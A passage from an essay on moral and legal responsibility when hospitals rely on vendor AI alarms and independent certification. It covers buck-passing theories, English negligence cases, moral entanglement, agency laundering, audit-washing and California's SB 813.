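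A Post Office manager in 2000 who knew of no complaints could reasonably have accepted Fujitsu's word that Horizon was reliable enough for everyday bookkeeping. Prosecution was different from the start, because an error could send an innocent person to prison and the Post Office had a way to check for errors. By 2010, some of its staff knew about a bug and were discussing how to deal with it. The High Court judge who examined Horizon in 2019 said an official's refusal to investigate in 2013 was "bordering on fearfulness of what might be found". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions it reviewed.

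The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original version of Horizon could make such errors. On the strict view, an employee who only should have known is blameless unless her ignorance resulted from a wrong she knowingly committed. FitzPatrick could blame both her and an employee who knew, though perhaps not equally.

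The inquiry has not yet said publicly which employees knew. In July its chair, Sir Wyn Williams (2026), said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes of his report were still some months from completion. He had begun sending warning letters to the people and organisations he expected to criticise, so that they could respond before he published.

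## Does reasonable reliance transfer, share or end blame?

Some Post Office staff ignored evidence that should have worried them. Other buyers do everything that could be asked of them, and the system still harms someone. Ashby's director, for instance, could not have known that the vendor had deleted many of the missed cases before the outside tester checked its figures.

Suppose a fifth hospital, Easton, took the same care and dealt with an honest vendor. Its nurses used to catch 70 of every 100 sepsis cases in kidney patients early enough to treat them. With the alarm they catch 90, as the vendor's tests had suggested. One of the ten patients whose sepsis they didn't catch in time has died.

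The relatives at both hospitals want to know who is to blame. Perhaps nobody is, or the blame passes to the vendor whose word the hospital relied on, or several people share it. The hospital and the vendor may owe the relatives something even if neither deserves blame.

### Why blame might simply end

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his is highly confident that the tumour is benign. He defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Without the system, he would have trusted his own judgement and been right.

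Ashby's director has a simpler excuse, because she did not know about the deleted cases and that was not her fault. Easton's director knew that the alarm would miss some patients, so her defence is that the risk was worth taking. Lang and colleagues compare such defences to quality limits in manufacturing, where a customer may accept a batch with 2.5% defective goods. If a system diagnoses cancer correctly 97.5% of the time and doctors accept it as the standard of care, a doctor who follows it arguably does nothing wrong, even when its diagnosis is wrong.

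They object that this assumes the accepted standard is morally good enough. The objection would count against a director whose only defence was that hundreds of other hospitals used the same alarm. But Easton's director can point out that the nurses now catch sepsis early in 20 more patients in every 100.

Blaming nobody doesn't have to leave the family with nothing, though that worry may be why people resist the idea. New Zealand, for instance, pays for many injuries from medical treatment without asking who was to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that using an autonomous system doesn't always create a gap in responsibility, and that such a gap isn't always a problem. This seems right about Easton, but at Ashby it is right only about the director, because someone at the vendor deleted the cases.

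### Passing the buck

One could argue that at Ashby the blame passed from the director to the vendor, because the vendor invited her to rely on its figures. Philosophers have studied a similar move with beliefs, called *epistemic buck-passing*, in which someone whose belief is challenged refers the challenger to the person who told them. *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces* (Boyd, 2022) uses the example of a baseball score. If Ken tells a friend that the Blue Jays won, and somebody else doubts it, the friend can reply that Ken said so, and it is then up to Ken to defend the claim. The friend couldn't do this if she had watched the game herself, because she would not be relying on anyone else.

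Boyd sets out three theories of where this right comes from:

- Sanford Goldberg's theory from 2006 is that anyone who relies on a rational being's word relies on that being to have met its responsibilities as a source. A thermometer has no such responsibilities.
- On a second theory, the right comes from the rules for making statements. If people should assert only what they know, anyone who receives a statement may hold the speaker to that rule.
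- On a third, the speaker gives the listener an assurance and so takes responsibility for its truth.

On Goldberg's theory, Ashby's director can refer questions about the alarm's accuracy to the vendor's staff, but a nurse can't refer a question about a patient to the alarm, because it is an instrument.

McMyler (2013), in *The epistemic significance of address*, argues that only the people a speaker addresses may refer challenges to a belief based on what the speaker said back to the speaker. Ashby's director may do this because she asked the vendor a question and the vendor answered her. A director elsewhere who happened to see that answer in a forwarded email would have to defend her belief herself.

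McMyler's theory has an awkward consequence for Ashby. A review of his book *Testimony, Trust, and Authority* points out that, on his account, an insincere speaker does not take on the kind of responsibility that lets a listener refer challenges back to him. The director would then lose the right to refer challenges to the vendor because the vendor lied to her. The reviewer questions whether that is plausible, and it seems backwards. The vendor led her to believe that it stood behind the figure, and admitting that it never meant to should hardly release it from responsibility.

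Philosophers also disagree about how much the listener must contribute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, *reductionists* think a listener needs her own reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, while *non-reductionists* think she may believe him unless she has reason to doubt him. Goldberg holds that both sides can accept buck-passing. In *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, Baker and Clark (2017) distinguish a weaker and a stronger notion of buck-passing and argue that non-reductionists can use the stronger one to support their position and answer Goldberg.

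For a buyer, passing the buck in the weak sense might mean that the director can tell a questioner where the figure came from but must still defend her choice of source. In the strong sense, the vendor would take over all responsibility for justifying her belief. The director can probably claim only the weak sense, given Guerrero's doubts about experts who have a stake in the answer.

### When an adviser assumes responsibility

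English law has a counterpart to the theory that speakers give assurances. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank replied that the client could meet its ordinary business commitments. The client then collapsed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The agency had no contract with the bank, and the courts had generally not allowed claims for purely financial losses caused by careless statements.

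The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that such claims were possible. Lord Reid explained that a person who knows that someone is trusting his skill and judgement can decline to answer, answer while making clear that he accepts no responsibility, or simply answer. If he simply answers, he has accepted some responsibility for taking care, which lawyers call an *assumption of responsibility*.

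Whom the adviser was addressing matters here, as it does in McMyler's theory. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no such duty to investors who had relied on the published accounts when buying shares. The auditors had prepared their report to help shareholders supervise the company, not to help anyone decide what to buy. A hospital therefore has a better claim if it tells the vendor what it wants the figures for.

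The *Hedley Byrne* principle mainly helps someone who has lost money, such as a hospital that paid for an alarm it can't use. It could let Ashby recover its costs from the vendor, but it doesn't determine what Ashby owes the patient's family.

### From reasons to actions

The right to pass the buck concerns beliefs. Boyd distinguishes epistemic blame, for doing a poor job of finding something out, from moral blame, and doubts that acquiring a false belief is obviously a ground for moral blame. He also notes that someone can have an epistemic right to refer a challenge to another person even when doing so would be wrong all things considered. An argument from buck-passing to blame for a death therefore needs the further premise that whoever has to answer for a belief also has to answer for what the believer does because of it.

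An everyday case shows why this premise is false. Suppose a forager tells a cook that some wild mushrooms are safe, the cook serves them, and the guests fall ill. If the guests ask why the cook believed the mushrooms were safe, he can send them to the forager, but if they ask why he served mushrooms he couldn't identify, he has to answer for that himself. He may have a good answer, for example that this forager had supplied the restaurant for 20 years without a mistake.

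The medical director is in the cook's position. The vendor told her how often the alarm missed cases in its tests. She decided how many missed cases were acceptable, which wards would use the alarm, and whether the nurses would continue their rounds. Even if the vendor recommended all these choices, she was the one with the authority to make them.

She also made them for other people. If the cook had eaten the mushrooms alone, he would have risked only his own health. The patients at Ashby never agreed to rely on the vendor and had probably never heard of it. They relied on the hospital, which let them assume that somebody was watching over them. So a family that wants an explanation is right to ask the hospital, even if the hospital has to get part of the answer from the vendor.

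English law once excused the deployer in a similar case. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a metal tool splintered and blinded a worker in one eye. The manufacturer had hardened the tool badly, but the employer had bought it from a reputable supplier and couldn't have seen the fault. The House of Lords held that the employer was not liable. Parliament changed the rule for employees in 1969. If a manufacturer's fault makes work equipment defective and the defect injures a worker, the law now treats the employer as negligent too, and the employer can try to recover the damages from the manufacturer. The worker in *Davie* had not chosen the tool, and he might have found it hard to trace or sue its maker. Both points also apply to patients, although the 1969 statute doesn't protect them.

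Parliament changed who pays, but it did not make the employer's conduct any worse. Blame can move from one party to another only if the first party was to blame, and Ashby's director was not. She would be equally blameless if the false figure had come from an honest mistake that nobody could have caught, even though nobody else would then be to blame. The vendor at Ashby is to blame because of what its own staff did.

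The work of checking can pass from the director to the vendor beforehand. When the vendor answered her question and let her rely on the answer, it took on a duty to get the answer right, and she could reasonably turn to other things. This is probably the true part of the idea that blame transfers.

### When the contract disclaims reliance

Vendors often try to make the customer responsible for checking. Under many software contracts, the customer agrees that it has not relied on anything the vendor told it, or that clinicians will use their own judgement about every output. In *Hedley Byrne*, the agency lost because the bank had given its reference with a disclaimer, "without responsibility", but the case established that similar claims could succeed where there was no disclaimer.

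The theories of buck-passing suggest different views of such clauses. If the right to pass the buck comes from an assurance, a vendor that refuses to give one leaves the director to defend her belief alone. If it comes from the rules for making statements, the disclaimer matters less, because the vendor still stated that the alarm had caught 82 of 100 cases and should not have done so unless it knew this was true. Goldberg's theory probably supports a similar conclusion, because the vendor remains a rational being with responsibilities as a source, regardless of the contract.

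A disclaimer weakens the director's excuse. If she signs a statement that she has not relied on the vendor's figures and then relies on nothing else, she can't claim she thought the vendor was doing the checking. But she can learn little about this alarm from standard wording, since a vendor may use the same clause for good and bad products. She would learn more by asking the vendor to guarantee in the contract that the alarm caught 82 of 100 consecutive kidney cases, with none left out. Ashby's vendor might have hesitated to sign that. A vendor with sound data would have less reason to refuse, although its lawyers might refuse anyway.

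English courts limit the protection that disclaimers give. In *Pearson v Dublin Corporation* (1907), a city gave a building firm false information about an existing wall, under a contract that made the firm responsible for checking such details. The House of Lords held that the clause was no defence if the city or its agents had acted fraudulently. By the same reasoning, Ashby's vendor could not use a disclaimer to defeat a claim over the deleted cases.

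Honest but careless vendors have more room to disclaim. Since 1977, businesses in Britain have generally been unable to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and their disclaimers for other losses have to be reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed a dangerous chimney. The House of Lords let the buyer claim despite his disclaimer, partly because he knew that buyers like her would probably rely on his report and not pay for their own survey. The judges suggested that buyers of expensive or commercial property might get less protection. A large hospital with its own lawyers would presumably be treated more like a commercial buyer, while Dunmore, the small clinic that can't test the alarm, is a little more like the house buyer.

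None of these clauses binds the patients morally. The hospital can give up its own complaints against the vendor in return for a lower price, but not the patients' complaints.

### Can several people be fully to blame?

One party can deserve more blame for a harm without another deserving less. Suppose Ashby's outside tester had noticed the deleted cases and accepted a bribe to keep quiet. The tester would deserve a great deal of blame, and the vendor would deserve no less than before. Talk of passing blame on or dividing it up suggests that each harm comes with a fixed amount, as it does with compensation. If a court awards a family €300,000 and the vendor pays €200,000, the hospital owes only the other €100,000.

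The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that people who delegate a task to AI remain responsible for the result. In an example that Lang and colleagues discuss, hospital staff who use software to allocate scarce resources by a weighted lottery are as responsible for the outcome as if they had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues reply that the radiologist's case is different because he weighed the system's judgement against his own. They think he should not receive full blame, since he and the system worked together.

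That last step seems to assume that there is a fixed amount of blame, so any that falls on the system leaves less for the radiologist. Yet Lang and colleagues themselves say an AI system can't be blamed. A better reason to blame the radiologist less is that he had good grounds for deferring.

Several people can therefore each be fully to blame, but only if each did something wrong. At Brook, the vendor may have changed the software carelessly, and the director failed to recheck her certificate. In the PIP case, French courts found the certifier at fault even though the manufacturer had deceived it. Ashby's director did nothing comparable, so the vendor's guilt is no reason to blame her too.

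Ordinary people don't seem to treat blame as a fixed quantity either. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two online experiments with 780 participants in total. Participants read about an AI triage system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. They then judged the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who had designed it and the board that had commissioned it.

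In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met both the tracking and tracing conditions or failed them.

| Who was judged | Effect of the nurse having no control (first experiment) | Effect of failing the tracking and tracing conditions (second experiment) |
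|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Very large (*d* above 1.39) | None detected |
| IT staff (designers) | Medium to large (*d* above 0.73) | Clear but modest (about 2% of the variation) |
| Board | Medium to large (*d* above 0.73) | Clear but modest (about 3% of the variation) |

Cohen's *d* expresses the gap between two groups' average ratings in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.39 means about 92% of one group gave ratings above the other group's average. It made little difference whether the nurse had to authorise decisions or could only step in. Ratings of the AI system hardly changed in either experiment.

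When the system failed the tracking and tracing conditions, participants blamed the designers and the board more, but they did not blame the nurse less. Nurses may therefore get just as much blame even when the people above them have approved a system that nobody properly understands.

The experiments don't show how people would judge Ashby. The designers in them were the hospital's own staff, so no outside vendor or certifier had given anyone assurances. The second experiment also varied tracking and tracing together, so either could explain the effect. A follow-up could tell half the participants that the board had relied on an independent test and see whether they blamed the board less.

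### What remains when nobody is to blame

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) explains *moral entanglement* with the example of a child who angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner. The parents did not do it, but people expect them to apologise and help clean up, and would think badly of them if they only scolded the child. People are morally entangled with someone or something when it is unclear where their own agency ends and the other's behaviour begins. They then have reason to take on some of the duties of a person at fault, such as apologising, compensating the victim and explaining what happened.

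Goetze mainly discusses the professionals who develop AI systems. They choose the training data and decide when the system is ready, so its behaviour partly reflects their choices even when they couldn't have predicted it. He also extends the idea to people who deploy a system, because they determine what inputs it receives. So Easton's director, like the vendor's engineers, would be entangled with the alarm. The more the tie matters to someone's identity, the stronger it is, and a strong enough tie turns a reason to take responsibility into an obligation.

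Lang and colleagues propose *shared responsibilization*, in which the people involved voluntarily take on responsibility for things they are not to blame for. They would divide the work according to what each group normally does:

| Responsibility | Who should take it on | What it might involve at Easton |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the system's results | Hospital and clinicians | Telling the family what the alarm did that night and why the hospital used it |
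| Answering for harm afterwards | Hospital and clinicians | Apologising, and helping with the family's costs |
| Anticipating errors | Developers and their company | Looking for groups of patients in whom the alarm does badly |
| Preventing the same error again | Developers and their company | Studying the missed case and improving the software |

Lang and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a case that did not involve AI. In 2012 a New York hospital discharged a 12-year-old boy who died of sepsis soon afterwards. The hospital then introduced extra checks before discharge. They see the new checks as something the hospital owed the boy and his family, as well as a way to protect future patients.

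Lang and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers accept a responsibility gap in advance when they choose opaque systems, because they know that nobody will be able to foresee or explain every error. The choice isn't blameworthy, in their view, since rejecting a more accurate system would leave doctors with their own errors and biases. They conclude that taking responsibility for the system's errors is especially praiseworthy, while refusing is wrong but not blameworthy.

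The last part is hard to accept. Easton's director may not be to blame for the death, but if she knows she ought to meet the family and refuses, she seems to be to blame for refusing. Goetze more convincingly holds that victims can sometimes demand such a response, and that withholding it can be a further wrong.

The division of work also needs some adjustment. The developers can't anticipate errors caused by Easton's late laboratory results unless Easton tells them about the delays. Accepting responsibility for explaining an opaque system's output doesn't make a doctor able to explain it, but she can explain why the hospital chose the system, what staff saw on the screen and what they did next.

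Lang and colleagues also think that someone can take responsibility by saying "it was my fault" without being convinced it was. This could mislead a family that wants to know what really happened. In *Moral entanglement*, Goetze (2021) separates accepting fault from taking on obligations and from fulfilling them, which gives the director a more honest option. She can tell the family that the hospital chose the alarm, that the alarm missed their relative, and that she will find out why, without confessing to a mistake she didn't make.

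She will need the vendor's help to keep that promise, but a vendor that did nothing wrong may see no reason to spend weeks on one missed case. Before signing the contract, Easton could add a term requiring the vendor to hand over its records and investigate whenever the alarm misses a patient who dies.

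## Can certification hide responsibility?

Easton's director could have answered the family by saying that an independent body had certified the alarm. That might well have been true, but the family would not have learned why she bought the alarm or what she knew about its failures, and they might have stopped asking.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this kind of wrong *agency laundering*. A person launders agency when they obscure their own moral responsibility by bringing in a technology or process and letting it stop others from demanding an account. The name comes from money laundering, in which criminals hide the source of illegal cash by mixing it with a legal business's income.

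### The five conditions

One of their cases is the Houston school district, which used software called EVAAS to score teachers by their students' progress in tests. It dismissed teachers whose scores it considered too low. Nobody could practically check a score, because each one depended on all the others. On Rubel and colleagues' definition, someone launders their agency if five conditions hold, and they argue that Houston met them all:

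1. The person or organisation is morally responsible for some area. The district was responsible for hiring, promoting and dismissing teachers.
2. They give something or somebody else a causal role in that area. The district used EVAAS scores to decide whom to dismiss.
3. They credit it with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of students' progress.
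4. This obscures how far they caused the result themselves. The talk of reliability drew attention away from the district's choice to dismiss people over results that teachers only partly control.
5. They therefore fail to account properly for what happened. The district told teachers that they were ineffective, which the scores did not show.

The district's claim about students' progress could have been true without answering the teachers. The American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on such test scores.

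The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Rubel and colleagues imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She appoints a committee of people she knows want the same, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. Another head expects the same result but appoints a committee because she believes in running the department democratically. The second head owes her colleagues only an explanation of why she set up the committee, and she can give it.

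### From software to certificates

The definition covers any "process, person, or entity", so a certifier could take the software's place. Suppose a sixth hospital, Farley, wants to save money by cancelling its nurses' night rounds. Its director picks a certifier that has never refused a product, and asks it to assess the alarm but not the plan to cancel the rounds. The alarm passes, the rounds stop and a patient dies. The director tells the patient's family that independent experts approved the system.

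All five conditions hold. The director was responsible for care at night, and she used the certifier's approval to get her plan accepted. She presented the certifier as an independent expert, so the family now thinks experts made the decision that mattered. They may spend months writing to the certifier, which never considered the rounds.

A certificate may hide responsibility even better than software does. Few people would accept that a computer program should be held responsible for a death, but a certifier employs experts, and people reasonably let experts do some of their checking.

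Someone can launder their agency without having done anything else wrong. Easton's director was not to blame for her patient's death, but she would wrong the family if she gave them a certificate instead of her reasons. She might not mean to mislead them. Rubel and colleagues think their definition allows for accidental laundering, though they leave open how much it matters morally.

They also warn that a manufacturer can launder its agency by claiming that its system was too opaque for anyone to foresee the harm. The claim may be true of some of the alarm's errors. That would explain why nobody predicted a particular error, but the manufacturer would still have to explain why it sold a system whose errors nobody could predict.

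### Moral buffers and moral crumple zones

The engineer Mary Cummings uses the term *moral buffer* for a layer between a person and the effects of their decision that weakens their sense of responsibility. She was concerned with the screens officers use to plan missile strikes. Distance can greatly affect what people are willing to do. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, 65% of participants gave what they thought was the strongest electric shock when the victim was in another room, compared with 40% when he was in the same room.

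A certificate might have a similar effect on a director who signs the contract feeling that the certifier has made the decision. She would be just as responsible, but she might check less.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for situations in which the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, for instance, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

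Certification could make this worse. If everyone believes that the alarm is sound, a nurse's mistake looks like the only remaining explanation for a death. Similarly, British courts trusted Horizon, so they convicted the postmasters.

A moral buffer changes what someone feels, and it could affect even a director who later tells the family everything. A moral crumple zone is a mistake about who deserves blame, and the public can make it unprompted. Someone who launders their agency wrongs the people they owe an account. The three can occur together, and Rubel and colleagues note that an organisation can launder its agency through a human operator as well as through a machine. For example, Farley could put a nurse "in charge" of the alerts, give her no time to assess them, and refer the family to her.

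### Do labels make people less careful?

If certificates work as moral buffers, people should be less careful when they see one. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises the closest test, an online experiment in which 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those with a certified system trusted it more than the others trusted theirs (an average score of 3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87).

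Once people had used the system, its actual reliability mattered most, and certification no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. Bad performance disappointed people more when the system was certified, which lowered their trust in it. But certification also helped people using an unreliable system to follow its advice more often when the advice was correct.

The first effect is the worrying one for a hospital, because the director signs the contract before her staff have used the alarm. She may also be slower than the participants to correct her judgment through experience, since a missed case of sepsis can look like an ordinary death.

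Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether labels affect trust at all. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that a certification label increased trust in AI systems and willingness to use them. Labels that listed the principles behind them worked better than plain ones, and seeing a labelled system made people trust unlabelled ones less. The researchers recruited the first experiment's 128 participants through social media and direct messages.

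Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found that assurances about an automated adviser had almost no effect on trust. They asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an adviser. One group had a certified human adviser, and three had an automated one. The researchers told one of these three groups that an agency had certified the system as unbiased, told another that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences, and gave the third no assurance. News that the investment had succeeded or failed mattered far more to participants than the type of adviser or the assurances. The assurances did affect how well participants thought they understood the adviser, although participants had learned very little about how it worked.

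The name on the seal may explain some of the disagreement. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, but that people who trusted the institution behind a seal trusted the AI system more. A medical director who sees the name of a regulator she has relied on for years may react more strongly than a volunteer who sees an unfamiliar logo.

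A label's wording may matter too. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI before judging three scenarios about cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of the scenarios, but it made the AI seem more benevolent. Someone who attributes goodwill to software is already close to the third condition of laundering.

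The evidence that certificates act as moral buffers is therefore thin. These experiments mainly measured trust, vigilance and willingness to use a system, among people with little at stake. Researchers could test the idea directly by asking hospital managers to approve an alarm, telling half of them that it was certified, and asking how responsible they would feel if it missed a patient who then died.

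### Buying an audit for deniability

Critics of certification often suspect the motives of the companies that buy it. In 2024 the legal scholars Asaf Eckstein and Roy Shapira wrote about "compliance gatekeepers", outside firms that companies pay to check whether they are obeying the rules. A company might care less about what such a firm finds than about being able to say later that it hired one.

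Critics use the term *audit-washing* for audits that make a product look better checked than it is. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, point out that AI companies in a race may be tempted to exaggerate how well their systems perform or how responsibly they work. Outsiders' limited access to the systems makes exaggeration easier.

The hiring software company HireVue announced in January 2021 that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, read the audit report. He objected that it covered one narrow use and did not examine the facial analysis for which critics had attacked the company. (HireVue said it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments.)

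A company's reason for buying an audit is hard to prove, but one can ask whether any result would have changed its plans. If a hospital would have used the alarm whatever the auditor found, it did not buy the audit to help make that decision. It might still have had a good reason to buy one, such as a legal requirement or a wish to know which patients to watch more closely. The deep-fryer company in *Global-Tech* was easier to judge because it kept the crucial fact from its own lawyer.

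### What certification gives outsiders

The best reply to the charge of deniability is that a company with no outside check can deny even more. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that independent certification turns a company's internal practices into evidence others can examine and compare. Internal safeguards can disappear without outsiders noticing. Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, for example, and Microsoft closed its Ethics & Society division.

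Papakonstantinou and colleagues also point out that openness can put a company at a disadvantage. A company that publishes its system's weaknesses helps regulators, competitors and claimants' lawyers find them, while a rival that says little avoids this. If buyers insisted on certification, it could reduce the rival's advantage.

Certification can also link a named person to a decision. The EU declaration of conformity must state the name and function of the person who signs it, which gives an injured patient's lawyer someone to question. But a company could choose a junior employee with little influence over the product, who could then easily be blamed for other people's decisions.

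Audit records also give critics something to challenge. Engler could show how narrow HireVue's audit was because there was a report to read. In the PIP case, French courts could use the records of TÜV's inspections to work out when TÜV should have noticed the missing gel, and patients had a second company to sue after the manufacturer collapsed.

These benefits depend on what outsiders can see. Papakonstantinou and colleagues admit that an industry can capture its certifiers, and call for independent oversight, open methods and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. They compared ten existing standards, laws and other schemes, and rated only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label, as strong at giving the market a usable signal. A simple label helps people who would never read a 60-page report, but it is also the easiest kind of certificate to hide behind,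 so it needs an accompanying public report.

### Should a certificate block a lawsuit?

Some lawmakers have wanted to give certificates legal force. Under the version of California's SB 813 described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an *affirmative defence*, which could have defeated a claim even if the person suing proved everything normally required. The defence would not have covered intentional misconduct.

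Supporters saw this as a bargain. Developers would accept checks they could otherwise avoid and would have to show "heightened care", and in return they would face fewer lawsuits. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill as a predictable, voluntary alternative to heavy regulation, but urged caution about who would certify.

The committee's analysis set out the case against immunity, which weakens companies' reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed the bill.

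The safeguards were also weak. Each certifier would have audited its own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed a certifier's plans. He could have revoked a certifier's status after a certified product caused significant harm, but the people already hurt would still have faced the defence, because the product was certified when it injured them. The defence was also not expressly limited to developers, so a hospital that had used a certified alarm carelessly might have tried to invoke it.

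Suppose certification reduced serious injuries from ten a year to six (these numbers are invented). Four people would avoid injury, but the other six could lose compensation they might otherwise have won. Certified developers could pay into a fund for those six, which would make the arrangement much fairer.

Protecting certified developers from lawsuits could also make certifiers more lenient. Developers would pay far more for that protection than for a certification logo, and there would be fewer lawsuits to expose certifiers' mistakes.

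CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces how the legislature gradually removed these protections. A later version replaced the defence with a *rebuttable presumption* that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care. An injured person could still have won by proving carelessness, which an ordinary negligence claim requires anyway, so the presumption might have mattered mostly through its effect on jurors.

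The official summary of the final version mentions neither protection. The bill became law in September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets up a voluntary system in which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The agency has until 2028 to work out how to select and regulate these organisations. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that Connecticut passed a law in June creating a pilot programme for similar bodies.

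If certification doesn't protect developers from liability, they have less reason to seek it voluntarily. Buyers could give them a reason by requiring it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that SOC 2, a voluntary standard for data security audits, became practically compulsory once large customers refused to deal with suppliers that had not passed an audit.

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a more demanding system in 2019. Governments would set the results they wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. The regulators would compete for the business of AI companies, each of which would have to buy one regulator's services. A regulator whose clients kept missing the targets could lose its licence.

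Clark and Hadfield suggest that competing regulators could develop better methods faster than a government department. Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, but the government could prevent this by measuring results itself. That is fairly easy for car crashes and much harder for missed cases of sepsis. Their proposal does not depend on a liability shield. California's law also provides for state-approved private assessors, but companies there don't have to use one.

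### Signs of laundering

A hospital that relies on a certifier may be dividing the work honestly or hiding behind the certificate. Some questions help to distinguish the two:

| Question | Honest division of labour | Laundering |
|---|---|---|
| What did the certifier see? | Everything relevant, including the nurses' complaints | Only what the hospital expected to pass |
| What if the certifier had refused? | The hospital would have changed its plans | The hospital would have looked for another certifier |
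| How does the director explain cancelling the night rounds? | She gives her reasons | She produces the alarm's certificate |
| Who answers for the results? | The hospital, whether they are good or bad | The hospital takes credit for lives saved and refers deaths to the certifier |
| What can the public read? | A report that includes what the certifier left out | The name and logo |

No single answer is conclusive. For instance, a vendor may keep part of a report confidential to protect patients, and a hospital may buy an alarm that is already certified. The director's explanation deserves the most weight because it directly concerns the fifth condition of laundering.

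Rubel and colleagues discuss a court that tried to ensure such explanations were honest. In *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge sentenced a defendant after seeing his score from COMPAS, software that predicts whether people will reoffend. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it. It also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required reports containing them to carry warnings about the software's limits.

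Rubel and colleagues think this ruling left responsibility with the judge, but they acknowledge that he might have found his reasons only after seeing the score. To avoid the same suspicion, a hospital could write down before switching the alarm on why it chose the alarm, what the certifier did not check and who will be responsible for those parts.
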